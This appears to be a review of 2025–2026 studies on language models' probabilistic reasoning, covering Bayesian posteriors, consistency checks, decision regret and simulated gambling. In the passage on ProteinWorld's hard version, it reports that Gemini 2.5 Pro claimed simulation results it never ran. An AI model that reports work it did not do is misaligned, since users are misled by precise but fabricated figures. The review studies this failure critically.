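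Two rows of the table give 45% for different reasons, so a single answer cannot identify the error. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) avoids this problem by changing the base rate while keeping the evidence fixed. In one set of questions, a test detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. For base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, the correct posteriors are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. Jhang converts the answers and base rates to log odds and fits a line whose slope estimates a. A model that ignores the base rate gives the same answer all three times, so its slope is 0. If a model uses the base rate properly but misreads the false-alarm rate, its slope is 1 but its line is too high or too low.

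The main round of Jhang's study covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models. In a later round, a short written breakdown of the update reduced the average error to near its minimum. But asking for several candidate answers with a weight on each produced an average error 2.75 percentage points higher than asking for the candidates alone.

### Calculating a posterior in an invented world

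*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the most thorough test of the multiplication step. Its program, ProteinWorld, generates classes of protein, attributes and laboratory experiments, and links them with random probability distributions. The prompt gives the model all these distributions, a starting probability for each of eight classes, and the results so far. The model outputs a probability for each class and chooses the next experiment. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, so a formula gives the correct posterior.

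In a smaller example, four classes were equally likely at the start. One measurement was about 29 times as likely under a class called Xylocorein as under one called Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two. The correct posterior is therefore 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave 64.3% and 35.7%, which would be correct if the measurement were only 1.8 times as likely under Xylocorein. The model updated too little on the measurement. This error cannot be base-rate neglect, because all the classes started out equally likely. With reasoning on, the model gave the exact answer.

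Filbry and colleagues measure such gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each hypothesis, one divides the correct probability by the model's and takes the logarithm, then averages the logarithms using the correct probabilities as weights. Gemma's answer without reasoning gives

0.967 × ln(0.967 / 0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033 / 0.357) ≈ 0.32.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree perfectly and largest when the model rules out a hypothesis that is still possible. If two hypotheses are equally likely and the model is certain of one, the divergence would be infinite, so the researchers replace zero probabilities with one in a million, which makes it about 6.2.

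The researchers also had models play twenty questions, in which the player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody knows the true probabilities in this game, so they tested each model against its own estimates. They asked the model how likely each answer would be for each candidate animal, multiplied the estimates for each animal, and compared the results with the model's overall judgement of which animals still fitted. A model with strange ideas about animals could score perfectly if its overall judgement followed from its separate estimates.

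Without reasoning, all five models drifted far from the reference after a few pieces of evidence in both tasks. As a result, their final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than the one given by a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. In twenty questions, the weaker models' final probability for the right answer was close to zero.

Reasoning closed most of the gap for the three models that supported it. In the simple ProteinWorld, their divergence stayed near zero regardless of the number of results, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips or answers cut off when the model reached its token limit before the final division. Models often kept rechecking a correct posterior for thousands of tokens.

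The improvement in twenty questions was smaller, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Some of the improvement may also come from a change in measurement, because the researchers used next-word probabilities when reasoning was off and stated probabilities when it was on. ProteinWorld is the cleaner comparison because the models stated their probabilities with reasoning on or off.

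In the hard version of ProteinWorld, attributes depend on one another in complicated ways and no formula gives the posterior. The practical way to estimate it is to simulate many random cases and count how often each class produces the observed results. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The table shows the model's answers in one example with four classes and the divergence calculated from each answer.

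| Class | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| Divergence | – | 1.1 | 4.9 | about 0 |

When Gemini had no way to run code, it set up the problem correctly and wrote that it needed a simulation, then reported results as if it had run one. When it was told not to simulate, it reasoned from typical attribute values, ignored how much they vary, and excluded two classes that together had a 42% chance of being right, so no later evidence could have restored them. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation with a million draws per class, and it matched the Bayesian program over the full set of runs.

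The invented simulation is the most worrying of these failures for people seeking advice, because the answer includes a sound method and a precise figure. Not all models did this. Gemma 4 31B's output included a note that it could not run code, followed directly by an approximation.

Some earlier systems avoided the problem by doing the multiplication outside the model. One, BED-LLM, uses the model only to estimate how likely a particular answer is for a particular animal, and calculates the rest itself. Filbry and colleagues found that three 2026 models with reasoning guessed as many animals when they handled the whole procedure from a single prompt as they did with this kind of scaffolding. This suggests that the scaffolding now adds little, though it doesn't prove that the models' probabilities were right.

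### Learning a coin's bias from examples

ProteinWorld states how likely each result is under each hypothesis, but a model given tosses of a coin with unknown bias has to estimate the probability of heads from those tosses. If every bias is equally likely at the start, then after k heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For example, after three heads in four tosses, it is 4/6, or about 67%.

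Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open models from 2023 and 2024 in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* by reading their next-word probabilities. Without any sample tosses, every model favoured heads. Adding a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time" barely changed the predictions of versions without instruction training, which gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-trained versions did better, mainly when the stated percentage was near 0% or 100%. Sample tosses worked better than descriptions. As few as three brought the models' predictions noticeably closer to the correct bias, although the predictions still did not match it after a hundred.

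The researchers conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires but start from poor beliefs, so most of the error would come from a wrong base rate. One of their own results complicates this conclusion. They showed the models 100 tosses of a coin that changed halfway from 75% heads to 25%, and a rule that gives older tosses less weight fit the models' predictions best. In this rule, each new toss multiplies the weight of everything before it by a factor γ, where 1 means no forgetting. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version. Instruction training also lowered γ for Gemma 2 but raised it for Mistral 7B.

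Forgetting earlier tosses makes sense if the coin's bias may change, but it is a mistake if the bias is fixed. Suppose a coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses and then lands heads three more times. The formula above gives a 51% chance of heads on the next toss. With γ at 0.88 the chance would be about 66%, and at 0.47 about 95%, which would look just like the hot-hand fallacy. This fit cannot show whether these models forget as fast when the coin never changes.

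*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) did use coins with a fixed bias. The researchers showed seven older open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 tosses one at a time. The smaller models' probabilities stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The researchers call the larger models overconfident, but the way they measured the probabilities could also explain the result. They asked each model to predict the next toss and recorded the probability it gave to each answer option. Yang and Zhang's experiments showed that models tend to name the likelier outcome almost every time, so a model could have a sensible estimate of the coin's bias and still look overconfident on this measure.

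A second task supports the idea that knowing the hidden quantity and using it are separate skills. The models had to work out from film ratings which of four types a viewer belonged to, then predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions were not reliably better.

### Whether success is memorised

The mammogram problem and similar problems have been in print for decades, so a model may answer them correctly from memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this concern. A model may have seen the test question itself, or thousands like it, in which case solving one more is closer to completing a pattern than to reasoning. The usual remedy is to replace a fixed question with many controlled variants.

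In an early test, *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) removed the figures from a mammogram problem and asked two GPT models for a numerical answer. Both answered 10%. The researchers expected 7.7% and took 10% to be the base rate repeated without an update. But if the base rate were 10%, the right answer would be higher than 10%, because a positive result should raise the probability. A problem without figures also has no single right answer, so the test shows little about whether the models were answering from memory.

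Changing the story gives a clearer test. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) turned the problem into a puzzle for schoolchildren. A lost card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it, and 10% of the time when it is not. The cat says that the card is not next to it. Out of 100 lost cards, 90 are next to the cat, and the cat lies about 18 of them. The other 10 are not next to the cat, and it tells the truth about 9 of them. The cat therefore says "not next to me" 27 times, and the card is next to it in 18 of those cases, or 67%. Someone who ignored the 90% would put the chance at 18%.

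Reasoning models from early 2025 sometimes reached opposite conclusions about this puzzle. They counted cases only when the prompt suggested it, and even then inconsistently. Their mistakes may not be due to poor probability judgement alone, because the prompt also gave the coordinates of ten objects in a picture, which the models had to use to work out which book was beside the cat.

ProteinWorld is the best evidence that memorized answers cannot explain the success of current models. Its names and numbers are new in every world, so models have no answer to remember, yet models with reasoning calculated the simple posteriors almost exactly. Jhang's scenarios were also new. The models may well have learned the method from textbooks, but people learn it there too.

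The two studies above put every necessary number in the prompt, which people asking for advice rarely do. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, had the models estimate the numbers themselves. GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The researchers could then compare each model's updated estimate with the one implied by its own figures.

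The two were close, as they are for people. But in at least 99% of the trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the posterior 100% for any nonzero base rate, so the experiment could hardly have detected base-rate neglect. Answering 0% is itself an error in assessing the evidence, since something very rare is still possible. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it gave the shares first, compared with a median of 95% when it gave them last. Giving the shares first made the model more consistent, but also more certain than it should have been.

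### Consistency between answers

An adviser who calculates correctly can still lose information when stating the result as a number. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about each case from a large number of its responses, then tested how much of that belief a single stated probability conveyed. For the best models, the stated probability retained more than 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power, so reporting a single number seems to lose little. It was a much poorer summary for weak models, whose actions also matched their inferred beliefs less closely.

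Stated probabilities should also be consistent with one another. Someone whose probabilities are inconsistent can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to them but together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it does not. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one of them will pay, so the buyer loses 10 cents either way.

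Filbry and colleagues looked for such contradictions in three models' answers to questions about future events in politics, business and other areas. They used ten scenarios to test each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half the scenarios. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

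When the questions came in one conversation, contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models had their earlier answers in context, and subtracting an earlier answer from 100% is easy, so the drop is weak evidence of a settled belief.

The high rates in separate conversations also need some discounting. The researchers counted even small deviations and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so random variation could produce a contradiction. At least one pair of supposedly equivalent questions differs in meaning, because a court can temporarily block a rule without striking it down. But some gaps are too large to dismiss, such as when Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who asks about a risk in one chat and about safety in another could get contradictory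 advice.

### How GPT-5's errors differ from people's

Some human probability errors involve two events and no updating. In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, Linda is a bright former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Many people commit the conjunction fallacy by judging that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bini and colleagues label the problem base-rate neglect, but it contains no base rate. In the related disjunction fallacy, people rate "A or B" as less likely than A alone.

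*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5, a model from August 2025, with 553 Americans questioned shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had estimated 78 probabilities of Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning particular states, alone and in combination. The researchers ran GPT-5 once per person, with the same questions and a prompt that gave it that person's age, sex, education and home state. They let it see only its last seven answers, to imitate human memory.

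| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements with a conjunction error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Of these, "A and B" rated above both A and B | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Judgements with a disjunction error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Of these, "A or B" rated below both A and B | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Correlation between the two kinds of error | 0.03 | 0.97 |

GPT-5 differed from the human participants in the pattern of its errors, not just in how many it made. People often rated a combination of events as more likely than both of its parts, but GPT-5 almost never did. Its probabilities for the two candidates in a state almost always added up to 100%, while people's totals were off by 25 percentage points on average. GPT-5 runs with more conjunction errors nearly always had more disjunction errors too, whereas the two were unrelated in people.

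Imannezhad and colleagues infer that a single mechanism produces both of GPT-5's errors, and they liken it to an early model of human judgement that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory. They concede that the correlation may instead be a side effect of how few errors there were. Ordinary arithmetic offers a simpler explanation. By the addition rule,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If a model gives Trump 90% in Missouri, 70% in Ohio and 72% in both, the conjunction is 2 points too high, because winning both states can't be more likely than winning Ohio. Adding the two single-state probabilities and subtracting the conjunction then gives 88% for at least one of the two states, so the first error puts this figure 2 points below Missouri alone. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it would account for both the correlation and the almost identical error rates. The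 choice of states may also have added to the correlation, since roughly half the runs used one set of three states and half another, and both error rates differed strongly between the sets.

GPT-5's training data included the result of the 2020 election, which might have reduced its errors. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 of the profiles, using the 2028 election and unnamed candidates. The error rates were even lower, at 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, so exposure to the result does not explain why the model made fewer errors than people.

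## Choosing and betting when the odds are known

A model can state the right probability and still give bad advice, because a good recommendation also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. When the prompt gives this information and reasoning mode is on, several models from 2026 almost always choose in line with the probability they state. Without reasoning, some of them often do not. Models made much worse decisions when betting repeatedly, and went bankrupt many times at a simulated slot machine. But those experiments used small or older models and do not show that the models misjudged their chances.

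### Splitting a bad recommendation in two

Suppose the person with the positive screening test has a 7.5% risk of disease and must decide whether to start treatment. On a single scale of harm, a missed disease scores 0.8, a needless treatment 0.2, and a correct decision 0. The expected harm is 0.925 × 0.2 = 0.185 with treatment and 0.075 × 0.8 = 0.06 without it. Treatment is the better choice only if 0.8p > 0.2(1 − p), where p is the risk of disease, so the risk must be above 20%. A model that recommends treatment at 7.5% therefore adds 0.125 to the expected harm, an avoidable increase that decision theorists call regret.

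Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide regret into a part that comes from a wrong probability and a part that comes from a choice that does not fit the stated probability. Let L(a, p) be the expected cost of action a at risk p, and let p* be the true risk. The best action is the cheapest one at p*. The implied action is the one that would be cheapest if the model's stated risk were true. Then

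total regret = L(recommended, p*) − L(best, p*),

belief loss = L(implied, p*) − L(best, p*),

optimization residual = L(recommended, p*) − L(implied, p*),

and the total is the sum of the belief loss and the residual. In the screening example, the same advice can have different causes.

| Stated risk | Recommendation | Belief loss | Residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | Treat | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
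| 40% | Treat | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 15% | Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | Do not treat | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |

A needless treatment harms the patient equally whether the model's stated estimate was 7.5% or 40%. If it was 40%, the model needs better estimates, but at 7.5% it needs to use the estimate it already has. Training can target either fault, though when Sun and colleagues trained small models, fixing one often did little to fix the other.

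A stated risk of 15% is twice the true risk but does no harm here, because both figures are below the 20% threshold. It would do harm if the loss were 0.9 for a missed disease and 0.1 for a needless treatment, because the threshold would then be 10%, between the two figures. The residual can also be negative, as when a model outputs a risk of 40% but correctly advises against treatment, perhaps because it used a different probability when choosing.

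### Current models when the costs are stated

To measure both parts, Sun and colleagues built a test in which counting gives the right answer. The model receives a table of past cases, each with an outcome and up to five yes-or-no features, and must judge a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present. For each possible number of features, the table contains 50 cases, and the share with positive outcomes exactly matches that chance. In separate conversations, each model stated a probability for the new case and made nine decisions, with costs that set the probability threshold at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.

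GPT-5.5 on medium reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on high reasoning made no costly mistakes at any threshold when problems had one feature or none. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large residuals even on these easy problems. The table below covers the harder problems and gives each regret as a percentage of the largest regret the costs allow. In the screening example that maximum is 0.8, so a regret of 0.125 would appear as 15.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran with low reasoning instead of none.

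| Model and reasoning | Belief loss, 3 features | Residual, 3 features | Total, 3 features | Belief loss, 5 features | Residual, 5 features | Total, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
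| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Reasoning hardly changed the quality of the probabilities GPT-5.5 stated, but it greatly improved the model's choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well with or without reasoning, and the small differences in the table are within the margin of error. Qwen 3.6, a smaller open model that ran without reasoning, had the worst result. With three features, its regret was 14.9% of the maximum, and 13.1 points of that were residual.

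When a choice doesn't fit the stated probability, the model could have weighed the costs badly or used some other probability. To find out which, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its stated probabilities without the table of cases and asked only for the decisions. With reasoning, its choices fitted the probability every time. Without reasoning, they contradicted it in 12% of decisions, almost as often as before, which suggests that the mismatches came from weighing the costs badly. The choices made without reasoning were also inconsistent with one another in 10% to 18% of the problems, depending on the number of features, in that no single probability could justify all nine decisions. This never happened with reasoning.

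The prompts required a one-line answer and no other text, so a model without reasoning could not write out the two expected costs. In an ordinary chat, a model can show its working even when reasoning mode is off, and it might then do better.

Some of the belief loss may also come from which past cases the models count, rather than from miscounting. The models weren't told that only the number of features matters, so they might look for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. With five features, there are ten ways for two to be present, so the 50 cases with two features include only about five of each combination. When the researchers used the share among exact matches as the correct answer, the regret of GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell to about zero. It seems to have counted correctly but relied on about five cases when it could have pooled 50. This resembles the human tendency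 to trust small samples, although the model wasn't told that it could pool the cases.

### Whether a stated probability explains a choice

Calculating regret requires knowing how bad each outcome would be, which people asking for advice seldom specify. A model that states a 40% risk and advises against treatment may simply be giving great weight to the harm of needless treatment. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works out what can still be tested without that information.

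Their main test checks whether the model's choice reveals anything about the patient that its stated probability does not. Suppose a model states a 30% risk for 100 patients, diagnoses the disease in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If the 30% figure summarizes everything the model used, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 40% of the diagnosed patients are ill but only 20% of the others are, the model's choices contain information that its stated probability left out.

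The researchers ran GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025, on four diagnostic tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used simulated children with fever or persistent crying. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test.

Most of the failures were small. Using a model's choice as well as its stated probability to predict who was ill reduced the average squared error by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the margin of error included zero. This fits the earlier finding that a strong model's stated probability contains most of the information in its inferred belief.

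A model can also fail the test without misreporting its beliefs. The test allows any weighting of outcomes, as long as the weights depend only on the choice and whether the patient is ill. If a model's honest estimates are too low for older patients, and it also diagnoses older patients more readily at the same stated risk, its choices and probabilities together would predict illness better than its probabilities alone, so it would fail.

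Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a higher stated risk moves the choices towards diagnosis. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. The results for six others were consistent with this pattern but inconclusive, and Llama 4 Scout's choices about fever violated it. Passing both tests would show only that a roughly rational decision-maker with the stated belief could have made the same choices, not that the model holds that belief.

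Language models can do well on these tests and still give inconsistent probabilities. If a fact about the patient is unknown, the overall risk should equal the average of the risks for each possible value of that fact, weighted by how likely each value is. The language models' estimates usually missed this average by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and no language model was consistently the best.

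### One bet at stated odds

Choosing between a gamble and a sure sum is simpler, because the prompt gives all the odds and payoffs. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports such choices for nine models. Five (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-nano) accepted at least 94% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the sure sum, and at most 10% of those that were worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 84% of the better gambles and 11% of the worse ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, accepted 54% of the worse gambles.

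When a gamble and a sure sum were worth the same on average, most models chose the sure sum. This is a risk preference rather than an error about chance, and Bini and colleagues also found human-like risk preferences in the flagship models of 2024. The 2026 study found little loss aversion, another common human preference, in which a loss counts more than an equal gain. Its estimates of the relative weight given to losses ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 is neutral and estimates for people are often around 2.

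Other studies suggest that such estimates mean little for some models. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Qwen3 models with reasoning gave losses and gains about equal weight. Several models without reasoning accepted bets more often as the possible loss grew, so they had probably misread the task. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that when the alternative was a sure loss, GPT-4.1 gambled more than the older GPT-4o, which gambled more than the even older GPT-4.

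A gambler who can choose the stake also has to decide how much to risk. *KellyBench* (2026), a test of betting over long periods, builds on a rule that John Kelly published in 1956 for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a bet that wins with probability p and earns r dollars of profit per dollar staked, the share of one's money to stake is

p − (1 − p)/r.

If a bet has a 40% chance of returning three times the stake, r is 2 and the rule gives 0.4 − 0.6/2, or 10%. If the chance is 30%, the rule gives −5%, so the right stake is zero. Because the rule sets a share of current wealth, the stake in dollars should fall after a loss, even when the bet is good.

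### A slot machine that loses money

In the 2026 version of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues had six models play a slot machine with a 30% chance of returning three times the stake. Every dollar staked lost 10 cents on average, so the best decision was not to bet at all. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. In one version of the game every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose a stake from $5 to $100 each round. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, spread over 32 prompts.

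| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Rounds, $10 bets | Rounds, free bets | Total staked, $10 bets | Total staked, free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $18 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $26 | $82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $58 | $177 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $51 | $483 |
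| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $90 | $570 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $38 | $182 |

The rules explain part of the difference in bankruptcies. A player who bets $10 a round cannot lose $100 in fewer than ten rounds, and every model's games with $10 bets averaged fewer than ten rounds. A player who bets everything has a 70% chance of going bankrupt on that bet. When Gemini could choose its bet size, about two fifths of its bankruptcies came from its first bet.

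The total staked is a better measure of how bad the decisions were, because the expected loss is 10% of it. The expected loss per game rose from about $9 to $57 for Llama, and from less than $3 to about $8 for GPT-4.1-mini. All six models did worse with free bets, but several usually stopped before losing much.

To separate the effect of choosing the bet from the effect of its size, the researchers gave both versions the same maximum bet of $10, $30, $50 or $70. In the fixed version, every bet had to be the maximum, while in the free version the model could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher with free bets at every maximum, even though the average bet was smaller. Some of this gap came from fixed-bet games in which the model never bet. GPT-4o-mini played only 36% of games when the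 only possible bet was $70, but it always played when it could choose the amount.

A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B added one freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average rounds | Bet again after first loss | Average stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 1.0 | 18% | $68 |
| Model picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 1.9 | 45% | $37 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 15.9 | 100% | $31 |
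| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | 15.1 | 100% | $31 |

Llama went bankrupt most often when it could revise its stake, even though its bets were smallest then. It kept playing a losing game, which will bankrupt almost anyone who plays long enough. Gemma 2 9B showed a smaller effect in the same direction, with bankruptcies rising from 1% to 15%. Lee and colleagues conclude that being able to choose a new stake after a loss is what allows models to chase the loss. Asking for a new amount every round may also have encouraged the models to bet again.

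### Bet size after wins and losses

When the models could choose how much to bet, they raised the share of their balance that they staked by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win. The researchers call the rise after losses loss chasing, but the 58% figure overstates how much more the models bet, because a loss shrinks the balance. A player who stakes $30 out of $100, loses, and stakes another $30 has gone from 30% of the balance to 43%, which counts as a 43% rise although the bet is the same. In the games where every bet was $10, the share still rose by an average of 10% after a loss.

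The measure also counts every decrease as zero, so random changes look like increases. Suppose a player tosses a coin before each round to decide whether to stake 10% or 20% of the balance. The stake doubles from one round to the next a quarter of the time, and every other case counts as zero, so the average rise is 25% after wins and losses alike. The models showed a rise of 28% after a win, which is so close to 25% that it is weak evidence of a hot-hand fallacy.

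Comparing stakes in dollars would help, but it could not show what the models believed. A player may raise the stake after a loss because a win seems due, which is the gambler's fallacy, or because only a large win would recover the money. The second reason requires no error about probability, since a player can want to get back to $100 while knowing that the chance of winning is still 30%.

The models' explanations point more towards trying to recover losses than towards a belief that the odds had changed. In five of the six models, phrases about winning back losses were more common with free bets, while phrases suggesting changed odds became more common in some models and less common in others. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes described three or four losses in a row as a possible "cold streak", which implies that more losses are coming, not that a win is due. These counts rely on keyword lists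 that nobody checked against human readings. Asking the models for their chance of winning before each bet would give clearer evidence. An answer that rose after every loss would show the gambler's fallacy, whereas a model that answered 30% and kept playing would have the odds right but still choose badly.

### Missing odds and self-chosen targets

The researchers knew the slot machine's odds, but only eight of the 32 prompts gave both the 30% chance of winning and the payout, which a player needs to calculate the average loss. Casino slot machines normally lose players money, so playing for long was still a poor decision in the other 24. But a model could have kept playing in those prompts because it overestimated the odds, which would be an error in estimating the odds rather than in choosing how to bet.

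Stating the odds helped only modestly. In four models for which the researchers report this comparison, bankruptcy with free bets was higher when the prompt gave both figures. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rate was 79% instead of 70%. But those prompts also tended to contain more of the other instructions, such as advice to look for hidden patterns, and bankruptcy rose with the number of instructions. Among prompts with the same number of instructions, the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower when both figures were given.

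Stating the conclusion worked better. The researchers told five models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once gave the best average result. When the models were free to bet up to $70, this instruction cut bankruptcies from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to zero for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction. Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%. Since the prompt had already given Llama the answer, a wrong estimate of the odds is unlikely to explain these bankruptcies.

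Instructions to set a target had a large effect in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues studied them in an investment game that offered a safe exit and three gambles each round. In the version for the two open models, the gambles were a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, and a 10% chance of 9 times. All three lose 10% of the stake on average, so a choice among them shows appetite for risk rather than skill at arithmetic.

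When the prompt told the six models to set their own target, their average bankruptcy rate nearly doubled, from 19% to 36%. The share of choices that went to the riskiest gamble rose from 26–32% to 38–42%. An instruction to maximize the reward had almost no effect on bankruptcy. The effect of a self-set target varied widely by model, with bankruptcy rising from 16% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini but staying at 11% for Gemma 2 9B.

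Taking more risk can be sensible when a player has a target. Suppose someone with $100 is determined to leave the slot machine with $200. Betting $10 at a time succeeds about 25% of the time. Betting just enough to reach $200 with one win, or the whole balance when it is too small for that, succeeds about 45% of the time and otherwise ends in ruin. A high bankruptcy rate under such a target is therefore not evidence that the player misjudged the odds, although it may be evidence that the target was badly chosen.

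When the prompt asked for a target, the models also raised it during play in about half the games, or in 25% to 37% counting only targets they stated outright. Someone who raises the target whenever it comes within reach has no stopping point, which is harder to defend than the size of any single bet.

### GPT-4.1 as a rich or poor gambler

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each session lasted at most 50 rounds. On average, the rich character played 1.1 rounds, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. Dubedy sees this as the pattern psychologists have found in people, who take more risks when they feel they are losing.

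The prompts explain much of it. The rich character had $10,000 and an instruction to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, so stopping almost immediately followed that instruction. The poor character had $50 and an instruction to take calculated risks. Dubedy acknowledges that the balances differed by a factor of 200, which makes the effect of wealth hard to isolate, but the instructions differed too. The study shows that a persona can strongly affect how long a model gambles, which matters to anyone writing one for a financial assistant, but not whether the model would treat a real user with little money the same way.

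The odds were hidden here too, so wins gave the player evidence about a machine's odds. The middle-income character bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses, which Dubedy links to the hot-hand fallacy. But one machine paid out 50% of the time and another 35%. If a player thought a machine was equally likely to be either of these, two wins in a row would raise the probability that it was the better one from 50% to 67%. Some increase in confidence after wins is therefore correct, as it was with the coin that might have two heads.

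On a third machine, losses did make a win more likely. The chance of winning started at 40% and rose by 5 percentage points with each consecutive loss, up to 80%. Every machine returned twice the stake on a win, so a bet on this one became profitable on average after three straight losses. From then on, a gambler who raised the stake because a win seemed due would have been right to do so.

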